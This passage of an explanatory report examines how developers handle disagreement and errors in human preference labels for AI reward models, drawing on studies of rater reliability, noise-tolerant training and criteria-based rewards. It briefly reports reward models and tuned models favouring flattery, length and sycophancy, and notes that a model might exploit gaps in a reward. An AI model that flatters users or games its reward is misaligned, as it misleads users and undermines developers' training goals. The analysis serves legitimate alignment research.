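On the two harm scales, 5 means no harm, and C gave the highest averages of the three raters (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), so by the rubric C saw the least danger in the answers. Jafari and colleagues instead read these scores as showing that C saw the most, and treat this as part of a single coherent position. C's interview supports a strict view of disclaimers, but the harm scores don't fit the rest of their account of C's outlook.

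Poor correlations between scores also don't mean that the psychiatrists would disagree equally often about preference labels. This version of the intraclass correlation counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. If C always scored one point below A, the correlation would fall, but they would still agree about which of any two answers was better. On boundaries, C's scores would make most pairs a tie.

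In the results table, disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, closely followed by those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest for those about ADHD. The abstract instead lists suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement. Scores for the suicide answers were on average 0.137 points further from the raters' mean than scores for the ADHD answers, a statistically significant but modest difference.

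Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same answer the same score again. Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States are enough to show that careful experts can disagree this much, but not to show how common such disagreement is.

### Many raters on the same conversations

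Google researchers had earlier studied disagreement among many more people. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States from a mix of age and ethnic groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers later dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation.

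Raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, her verdict on the conversation was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Letting a single "yes" decide the verdict magnifies mistakes. If a rater wrongly says "yes" to 1% of questions, at random, she will call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

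Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters agreed within each ethnic group. On a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two other measures, one of which was the share of raters who gave the most popular verdict, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The ranking therefore depends partly on the measure. Some groups were also small, with only 13 multiracial raters left after the removals. These comparisons cover only agreement within groups, so two groups could each be unanimous and still give opposite verdicts.

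The researchers also had a safety expert judge every conversation and five others verify the verdict. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% of all cases the expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. The experts may have recognised dangers that the raters missed. But they were also company staff, who write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter policy than the public would. The labels don't show how much of the disagreement comes from expertise and how much from values.

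Aroyo and colleagues removed raters from the DICES dataset who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Both are sensible warning signs, but psychiatrist C gave the same boundaries score to 92% of answers and had a reason for doing so. A developer who looked only at the scores might think C wasn't paying attention. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a better way to separate sincere differences of belief from raters' errors, poor task design and low-quality items.

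### A test for error or variation

Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. They begin with the "error" reading of a task, on which each item has one right label. A rater's tendency to give that label is

μ(item) + β(item) + ρ(rater) + σ(rater, item, occasion)

Here μ is the right label, β is how hard the item is for everybody, ρ is the rater's lasting habits, and σ is passing influences such as tiredness. On the "variation" reading, μ(item) becomes μ(item) + δ(rater, item), where δ is the rater's own settled interpretation of the item. She then makes an error only if her answer differs from what she herself thinks is right.

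To find out which reading suits a task better, they look at whether raters accept one another's reasoning. Their data come from an existing dataset called VariErr, in which four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people read all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and decided whether each one made sense. The test breaks these decisions down as follows:

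log-odds that a judge accepts a label = constant + item effect + judge effect + author effect + author–judge effect

The author is the rater who gave the label. The author–judge effect measures whether a particular judge is especially likely to accept a particular author's reasoning, after accounting for the other effects.

If the item effects vary far more than the others, some items confuse everyone and the raters otherwise behave alike. This favours the error reading, and the developer should spend her money on clearer items and instructions. If the author and author–judge effects vary far more than the item effects, certain people consistently understand one another but not the rest. This favours the variation reading, and she should keep raters' labels separate.

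| Effect | Variance in the VariErr data |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Author–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Author | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the variation reading describes this task better, but the result looks mixed. Their own rule doesn't clearly support that reading, because the author and author–judge effects vary much less than the items. The error reading doesn't fit either, since judges vary more than items. The researchers rely heavily on the differences between judges, but a judge may reject many explanations because she is hard to please, which would be a lasting habit (ρ), not a different view of particular items (δ). The estimate is also shaky because there were only four judges.

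They also counted a label as an error by the rater's own standards if she later said her explanation for it didn't make sense. A typical rater rejected her explanation for only about 7% of her labels, so such errors seem to have been fairly rare, although it is easier to accept an explanation than to give the same answer afresh. In Wu's experiment with swapped AI answers, people even wrote reasons for choices they hadn't made.

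A large author–judge effect wouldn't prove that raters hold different but equally good views. Chew and colleagues point out that two people may accept each other's reasoning because they share a bad shortcut, or because they are the only two who know the subject. To use the test on preference labels, a developer would need the same raters to judge many of the same pairs, explain their choices and come back later to assess everyone's explanations. A developer who only repeated a sample of pairs could still estimate random slips.

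### Is disagreement information or carelessness?

Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep raters' disagreements as information about how people see things, rather than reduce them to one supposedly right label. Xu and colleagues defend a strong version of it. They argue that developers train AI systems on preferences to fit the systems to human values, and that these values differ, so a dataset that stores one verdict per pair presents a false consensus. They therefore want developers to preserve this diversity as an end in itself, or *Selbstzweck*, a German term they take from Kant's moral philosophy.

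In one of their examples, from a task like the VariErr one, a hundred raters read the sentence "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside" and decided whether it followed that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said the first sentence didn't settle the question, and one said the two statements contradicted each other. The 17 have a reasonable point, because what is generally true of technology might not be true of electronics, but a majority verdict would not show that anyone had raised it.

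Xu and colleagues accept that some disagreement is still carelessness. They count sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty screens as sources of error, and recommend better training and clearer guidelines to reduce them. The lone vote for "contradiction" may well be an error of this sort. If raters hit that button by accident 1% of the time, we'd expect about one such vote in a hundred, but seventeen accidental votes for the same answer would be extremely unlikely.

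A developer needs all 100 answers to make this calculation. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's labels. This is good advice even for someone who thinks nearly all disagreement is error, because she needs the separate labels to find the errors. They also want developers to choose raters as carefully as survey researchers choose a sample, and to collect scores and corrections as well as choices between two responses.

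Some of the remaining variation may not deserve protection for its own sake. The most common cause that Zhang and colleagues found was length, and someone who wants 53 words about necklaces today may want 356 tomorrow. A developer could deal with most of that by letting users say how much detail they want. The case for protecting disagreement is much stronger with psychiatrists A and C, who disagree about what a chatbot should do for someone in distress. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, but neither of them thought the answer fit the rubric's description of a 3, which is an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive.

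## How can labels be corrected while the raters stay the same?

Developers can deal with bad labels without replacing the raters who gave them. They can test raters, collect more ratings, recheck doubtful pairs, give some raters' labels more weight, or change how the reward model learns. Each method needs a standard for deciding which labels are wrong, and the standards differ.

| Method | When a label counts as wrong |
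|---|---|
| Gold-label checks | It differs from an answer the developer fixed in advance |
| Repeated rating | It differs from what most of some population would choose |
| Relabelling suspect pairs | It differs from a model's verdict, or makes a reward model worse on a trusted set of examples |
| Weighting raters by accuracy | It differs from a hidden true preference, estimated from raters' agreement |
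| Noise-tolerant training | It differs from a hidden true preference, given an assumption about how often labels are wrong |
| Written criteria | It favours behaviour that the criteria tell the model to avoid |

### Testing raters with gold labels

A gold-label check hides some pairs with known answers among the ordinary ones. Raters who get too many of these wrong may lose a bonus, get more training or be removed from the project. The test is fair if raters are supposed to apply the designers' judgement, as they are on Coyne's extension view.

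The pass mark strongly affects how often random clickers pass and careful raters fail. Suppose the developer hides ten gold pairs and requires a perfect score. Someone clicking at random would pass about once in a thousand attempts, but a careful rater who agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time would fail 40% of the time. If eight correct answers are enough, the random clicker passes 5% of the time and the careful rater 99%.

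In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold pairs need near-certain answers and must look like ordinary pairs. They tested this with 90 raters on Prolific. Some gold pairs looked ordinary, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold pair right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than raters who missed one. This gap was larger for the ordinary-looking gold pairs, probably because an obvious instruction catches only people who aren't reading at all.

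To find gold pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues took the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of six datasets. The researchers suggest having experts filter the selected pairs. That seems wise, because the reward model was trained on earlier raters' labels, so checking new raters against these gold labels partly measures whether they agree with the earlier raters.

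Raters can also adjust their effort to the test. If the pass mark is 80% and there are a thousand gold pairs, a rater who is right 85% of the time is almost sure to pass, so she has little reason to work hard enough to reach 95%. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes extra gold pairs improve the test far more slowly than we would expect from ordinary statistics.

### Asking more people, or asking again

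Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of mistakes that vary from one rating to the next. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one rater's label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, so the goal is to estimate how the population splits. If 70% of people would choose goldfish poem A, the standard error of the estimated share is about 14 percentage points with ten ratings and about 5 with a hundred, but the share itself stays at 70%. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings are collected, so noise alone can't explain it.

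Five ratings on each of 10,000 pairs cost as much as one rating on each of 50,000, so developers have a reason to recheck only the labels that seem doubtful. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several ways to find these labels. Developers can use a language model to score both answers in a pair. They can also train eight reward models on the labels and flag pairs where the chosen answer scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower. A third option is to have six publicly available reward models vote on which answer is better. Developers then remove or flip the suspect labels.

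Flipping labels can improve the model trained on them. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping every label that a model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% in a dataset of summaries. The researchers trained one language model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then compared each with the same model before preference training. Flipping raised the win rate against that earlier model from 51.0% to 55.7% on the Anthropic data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. The researchers concluded that flipping had corrected more labels than it had made wrong, and they used the flipped labels as ground truth in all their other experiments. But a higher win rate shows only that the judge preferred the new model's answers more often, and the judge may not share the raters' standard.

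Some independent evidence suggests that many of the disputed Anthropic labels are doubtful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model that still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs after training on this data. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the raters both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous entries. Two separately trained models are unlikely to disagree with the same labels by chance, though they could share an idea of helpfulness that differs from the raters'.

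Another method uses influence functions to estimate how much each training label helps or hurts a reward model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. The developer then flips the most harmful labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels, then flipped the ones the method flagged. This raised accuracy by up to 14% on examples that favour concise answers and by up to 16% on examples that favour less flattering ones. When they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had corrupted, the reward model did better than one trained on Anthropic's original data. They suspect that they had also removed biases already in that data. They may be right, but trusted examples that favour concise answers will also make honest votes for longer answers look harmful.

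A model's objection doesn't prove that a rater made a mistake, so it would be safer to use models to find suspect pairs and then ask the original raters to judge those pairs again, pointing out any broken link or false claim. The developer should mix in some undisputed pairs so that raters don't assume a second request means they were wrong. If a rater changes her mind, the new label is a correction by her own standard, but flipping a label she stands by would replace her judgment with someone else's.

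### How the Dawid-Skene method weighs raters

A majority vote treats all raters alike, even if one is much more accurate than the rest. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' accuracy without any gold labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people who were bored or engaged, describes the procedure:

1. Estimate the right label for each item from the raters' votes.
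2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and that they vote A, B and B. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and the raters err independently. If A is better, the first rater is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the first is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So

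P(A is better) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A is 80% likely to be better, although the majority chose B, because the first rater's vote carries much more weight than each of the others'. B would be more likely only if at least six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 all chose it.

The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater instead of a single accuracy. This table gives the probability that she chooses each label, for each possible true label. It can show, for example, that she calls many clear cases a tie.

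### A careful minority can look careless

The method has no outside source of truth, so it scores raters by how well they agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". The method works well when most raters are trying to identify the same thing and usually succeed, but it goes wrong when some have a settled preference the others don't share.

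Suppose seven raters like short answers and three like long ones. Length decides their preference in 40% of the pairs, and all ten prefer the same answer in the other 60%. Everybody clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The method treats the larger group's view as the truth and estimates that its members are about 90% accurate. The other three match that view on 90% of the pairs where length doesn't matter but only 10% of those where it does, so their estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

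A rater who shares the majority's taste but clicks the wrong button 42% of the time also gets 58%. Asking every rater the same questions twice would distinguish this careless rater from a careful rater in the minority. If slips are independent, the careless rater would repeat her answer 51% of the time and the careful one 82%.

The method also hides how divided the group is. When seven raters vote for the short answer and three for the long one, these accuracies give odds of more than a million to one in favour of the short answer, even if the raters just have different tastes. Similarly, in the worked example with A, B and B, if B is the longer answer and the two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 belong to a minority that likes long answers, their votes for B may be their real preferences rather than mistakes.

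Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair has a "latent true preference", but say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer. The calculation still requires one, because it defines a rater's accuracy as how often she chooses that answer.

MultiPref's 227 raters had an average estimated reliability of 0.646, compared with 0.333 for someone choosing at random among A, B and a tie. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the scores listed first for each pair as coming from one rater, the scores listed second as coming from another, and so on. They found differences among these six made-up raters, but the estimates can't show whether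 any actual person is reliable.

The new labels raised the share of tied pairs from 12% under simple voting to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped tied pairs from training, so much of their method's effect came from removing contested pairs. They also gave less weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable raters disagreed, though with their preferred setting an evenly split pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

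Training on the new labels usually helped. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Dropping the pairs that raters said they felt least confident about instead brought Llama 3 to 45.2%, about half the gain from the full method, but slightly lowered its score on another benchmark. Language models judge the answers on both benchmarks, so these results don't show whether MultiPref's raters would prefer the new answers.

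### Training that expects some wrong labels

A developer can also leave every label as it is and change the training loss. *Robust DPO*, a variant of direct preference optimisation, assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of pointing the wrong way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen over rejected) − ε × L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

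where L is the ordinary loss. If ε is 0.1, this is 1.125 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose A is truly better, and write a for the ordinary loss when the label is A and b for the loss when it is B. The label is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so the average loss is

0.9 × (1.125a − 0.125b) + 0.1 × (1.125b − 0.125a) = a

The wrong labels cancel out on average, so the model learns as if every label were right. When half the labels are wrong (ε = 0.5), they carry no information, and the formula divides by zero. The guide puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data.

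The result depends heavily on the value of ε the developer picks. Of the ten people who read the goldfish poems, seven chose A. With ε = 0.1, the loss treats the true preference for A as (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%. With ε = 0.3, it treats the preference as 100% and counts all three votes for B as errors. If those three readers do prefer B, the developer has removed their preference through her choice of ε. She could defend her choice by asking the same raters twice and estimating how often they make mistakes.

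Some versions let the error rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the probability of a flipped label depend on features of the pair of answers. This is more realistic, since raters surely make more mistakes on long, similar answers than on answers that clearly differ.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability w, between 0 and 1:

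P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability that the true preference matches the recorded label. A w of 1 means the label is reliable, 0 means it is reversed, and 0.5 means it is uninformative. Suppose a rater picks B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.1. Setting w to 0 raises the probability of her label from 0.1 to 0.9. With one rating per pair, the model could treat every label to which it gives a low probability as reversed. The method therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from w = 1. It can then discount the few labels that don't fit the rest, but these may include correctly recorded labels that reflect unusual preferences.

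Researchers usually test such losses by deliberately flipping labels, so they know which labels are wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a test on safety data with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Losses with one fixed error rate were less affected by the flips than ordinary direct preference optimisation, but their results still got noticeably worse as more labels were flipped. The paper's new method did best at every flip rate. Random flips are probably easier to handle than real mistakes, because raters who are all fooled by broken web links err in the same direction.

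### Why a reward model can hide bad labels

Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people rarely notice when a choice isn't theirs. In another experiment, he swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. He trained two reward models on each version of the data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

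He measured accuracy, which is how often the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, and margin, which is how much higher it scores on average. DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell much more slowly, dropping by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%.

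The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If 90% of raters prefer A, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone swaps a fifth of the labels at random, only 74% of labels favour A, and the gap falls by more than half, to about 1.05. A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair hasn't changed.

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair at 10% but too strong at 30%. Random guessing gets 50%, and the original model was only about 17 points better, so a drop of 4.5 points removes about a quarter of its advantage. A developer normally has no clean copy of her labels to compare with, so she might attribute the drop to harder prompts or a different batch of answers.

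A shrinking margin is a better warning sign, but it isn't proof of bad labels, since honest disagreement among raters shrinks it too. Wu found statistical tests that could detect even 10% corruption, but they need several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. If removing a tenth of the labels' errors improves accuracy by only a point or so, a developer could easily miss the benefit.

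A reward model's own scores also don't show whether it has learned preferences. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the answer it scored highest. Every model's top score rose as it had more answers to choose from. But when the model trained on uncorrupted labels scored the selected answers, those chosen by the model trained with 50% of labels swapped were no better than random picks. That model had learned nothing about preferences and tended to rank answers by length.

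The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random. When he swapped the 30% with the largest margins, it changed its choice on 23%. If raters make most of their errors on pairs with small margins, a modest number of errors could change many of a reward model's choices. Both models are small, and Anthropic's labels already contained errors before Wu added more, so the halfway points may not apply to other reward models.

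### Adding examples against length and flattery

A developer who knows what her reward model gets wrong can add labels that train it to do the opposite. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority judgement with the choices of four reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For example, the models chose the longer version in 60.1% of cases, while people chose it in 33.7%.

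The researchers looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer used a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. These preferences could have trained the models to favour lists and jargon. By the paper's own counts, though, the labels disfavoured the other three features. The longer answer got the preference slightly less than half the time, as did the more flattering one. When only one answer was vague, the label favoured it in only about 4% of cases. Wrong labels therefore can't fully explain the biases, and flipping labels for long, flattering or vague answers wouldn't obviously have fixed the models.

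Bharadwaj and colleagues added new labelled pairs and kept the old labels unchanged. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and labelled the original chosen answer as better. Further reward-model training on these pairs and some ordinary ones reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

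| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

The reward models already preferred flattering responses less often than people did, so training them against flattery moved them further from the human majority. With only 100 pairs per feature, a rise of about four points in disagreement is weak evidence of harm, and whether the change counts as harm depends on the developer's standard. A developer who wants to match raters should count it as a mistake, but one whose policy is that chatbots shouldn't flatter can call it an improvement, as long as she doesn't claim to be following the raters.

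### Rewards built from written criteria

An ordinary reward model gives a single score without reasons, so a developer can't simply reduce how much it rewards flattery. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that makes this possible. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. Each covers one kind of behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mostly those on which the test answers differed.

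A language model scores an answer on every criterion, and the reward is the sum of each score times its weight. A made-up reward might have only three criteria: accuracy with a weight of 2, clarity with a weight of 1, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a weight of 0.5. A flattering answer that scores 3, 4 and 4 gets a reward of 12, while a franker answer that scores 4, 3 and 0 gets 11. If the developer changes the weight on sycophancy to −0.5, the flattering answer drops to 8 and the franker one stays at 11, so the franker one now wins without anyone relabelling a pair.

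Gaebler and colleagues set the starting weights without human raters. Each of the three models they were tuning, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, ranked sample answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fitted weights that best predicted those rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings had evidently favoured sycophancy instead of penalising it, and the explicit weights made this easy to see.

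They then raised the penalty directly and tested the effect by asking the models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution twice, once after the user said she liked it and once after she said she disliked it. A stronger penalty made the two ratings much closer in all three models. The effect carried over to written arguments, which they had left out of training. Some difference remained even with large penalties, partly because the language model that scored sycophancy sometimes scored it incorrectly.

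Written criteria can also keep some biases in the labels from reaching the model. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models tuned with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those tuned with the criteria changed little. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none recorded which of the two a recommendation favoured, so the reward could learn little of the stereotype. For the same reason, a developer can't directly reward good behaviour that the criteria leave out, and a model might exploit the gap. Gaebler and colleagues tuned their models on the best answers from a fixed set, so they don't know how well the reward would work if a model could search freely for high-scoring answers.

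No rater chose any of these standards. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of its models, turned it into criteria. The researchers revised the criteria, picked which ones to use and decided which weights to change. This is extension with the designers' judgement written down, which makes some corrections easy to justify. For example, anyone who accepts the constitution can agree that Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy was an error.

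Other adjustments have no such justification. Gaebler and colleagues could move the models' answers towards either side by changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments. They accept that this method can't determine whose values a model should reflect.

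## Does changing who the raters are correct the labels?

A developer may change who supplies the labels, because adjusting a reward's weights doesn't settle whose values a model should reflect. She might do this because the first raters were careless, because they didn't represent most of the public, or because she disliked their verdicts. The new labels could look the same in all three cases.

Suppose raters in group 1 tend to like direct answers and raters in group 2 tend to like cautious ones. When they compare a direct answer A with a cautious answer B, 80% of group 1 choose A, but only 30% of group 2 do. If s is the share of the pool that comes from group 1, the share of votes for A is

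0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s

A pool split evenly between the two groups gives A 55% of the votes, and a pool with 30% from group 1 gives it 45%. Even if no rater's preference changes, A loses its majority once group 1 falls below 40% of the pool.

If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, ideal tuning at β = 0.1 would magnify this ten-point change. The tuned model would go from writing A about seven times as often as B to writing B about seven times as often as A.

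A developer can change a rater community in at least six ways, and each can produce this reversal. Each made-up example below starts with 50 raters from each group and assumes that raters vote like the rest of their group unless training or a new rule changes their votes.

| Method | Example | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Removing raters | A quality check drops 30 raters from group 1 and 5 from group 2 | 45% |
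| Training raters | After training, only 60% of group 1 choose A | 45% |
| Replacing raters | 20 people from group 2 take the places of 20 from group 1 | 45% |
| Adding raters | 70 more people from group 2 join | 45% |
| Reweighting groups | Each group 1 vote counts as 0.6 and each group 2 vote as 1.4 | 45% |
| Letting the public write the rules | A new rule favours caution, and 90 of the 100 raters choose B under it | 10% |

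Removing raters who fail a check against gold labels can remove careful people who disagree with those labels. If cautious people wrote the gold labels, careful members of group 1 will fail the check more often than careful members of group 2. The filtering that flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts in the PluriHarms data has the same weakness, since nobody had shown that the old verdicts were wrong.

Training raters is ambiguous in another way, because it can teach them facts, such as what bleach does to wool, or somebody else's taste, such as a preference for the company's house style. Either could reduce the votes for A by the same amount.

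### Old verdicts in stored labels

Changing the raters doesn't change existing labels. Suppose a developer has 40,000 labels from the even pool and adds 10,000 from the pool with 30% from group 1, all on pairs like this one. A still gets 53% of all the votes. Unless the developer discards the old labels or gives them less weight, B gets a majority only once the new labels outnumber the old ones.

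Reweighting lets her use the labels she already has. In the even pool, group 1 casts 40 votes for A and 10 for B, while group 2 casts 15 for A and 35 for B. With the weights in the table, A gets 40 × 0.6 + 15 × 1.4 = 45 votes out of 100. Unequal weights make the result less precise. By a standard formula from survey statistics, these 100 raters provide about as much information as 86 equally weighted raters.

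A developer can reweight labels by rater group only if she knows which group each label came from. If she stored only the majority verdicts, she has to collect new labels. She also can't increase the weight of a group that has no raters in her data.

Labels from new raters don't change the reward model's scores until the developer retrains it, or the language model's behavior until the developer tunes it again. A company could truthfully announce that it had recruited a more representative panel while its chatbot still reflected the previous panel's preferences.

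### Do different raters produce different models?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differences between groups of raters carry through to trained models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each scored five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. Every group judged answers from the same set of 1,761, so the researchers could compare groups without also changing the topic.

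Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered scales, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in scores.

The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and repeated the comparison with seven language models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

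| Models compared | Quality | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −3.5 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| Trained on White raters' ratings, minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance).

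Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on White, liberal and female ratings as improvements over the others, based on the judgements of GPT-4o-mini, which matched those of human experts 85% of the time. Black and White raters saw different amounts of emotional awareness in the same answers, so a judge who shared the Black raters' view might have ranked the models trained on these two groups' ratings the other way round. The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but it doesn't show which raters were right.

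A developer can also change a model a good deal while keeping every rater. The researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's score for each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 3.9 |

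They conclude that disagreement is informative and that inclusive methods make models safer. The second claim is too strong, because all five datasets drew on the same people, so none included a wider public than the others. The datasets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 scores, while keeping one verdict per answer gives at most 1,761. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of answers.

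Majority voting may have done worse because about three raters scored each answer and could choose from five scores, so many answers would have had no majority. Having fewer scores probably doesn't explain the result, because averaging also leaves one score per answer and came close to the best result.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much more varied group. Their 1,500 raters were born in 75 countries and scored answers from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The researchers recruited UK and US samples to match the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, so that countries with many workers on the recruitment website Prolific wouldn't dominate their regions.

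The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed. Kirk and colleagues published a detailed profile of each rater alongside the scores, so other researchers can reweight the groups, but reweighting can't add the views of people who don't speak English.

Most raters said in a survey that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed far less about whether a model should be aligned with their values, and scores spread widely around an average of 54. The priorities they stated also correlated only weakly with their reasons for choosing particular answers, so a developer can't safely infer a group's labels from its stated principles.

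PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts. Some groups raised certain topics more than others, although every topic drew people from varied backgrounds. Adding raters to a project like this can change the prompts as well as the ratings, so comparing labels before and after would not separate the two effects. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every group the same material.

A varied pool may still have little effect if the developer keeps only one winning answer per prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either date can be defended. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three raters and three answers per prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority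 support.

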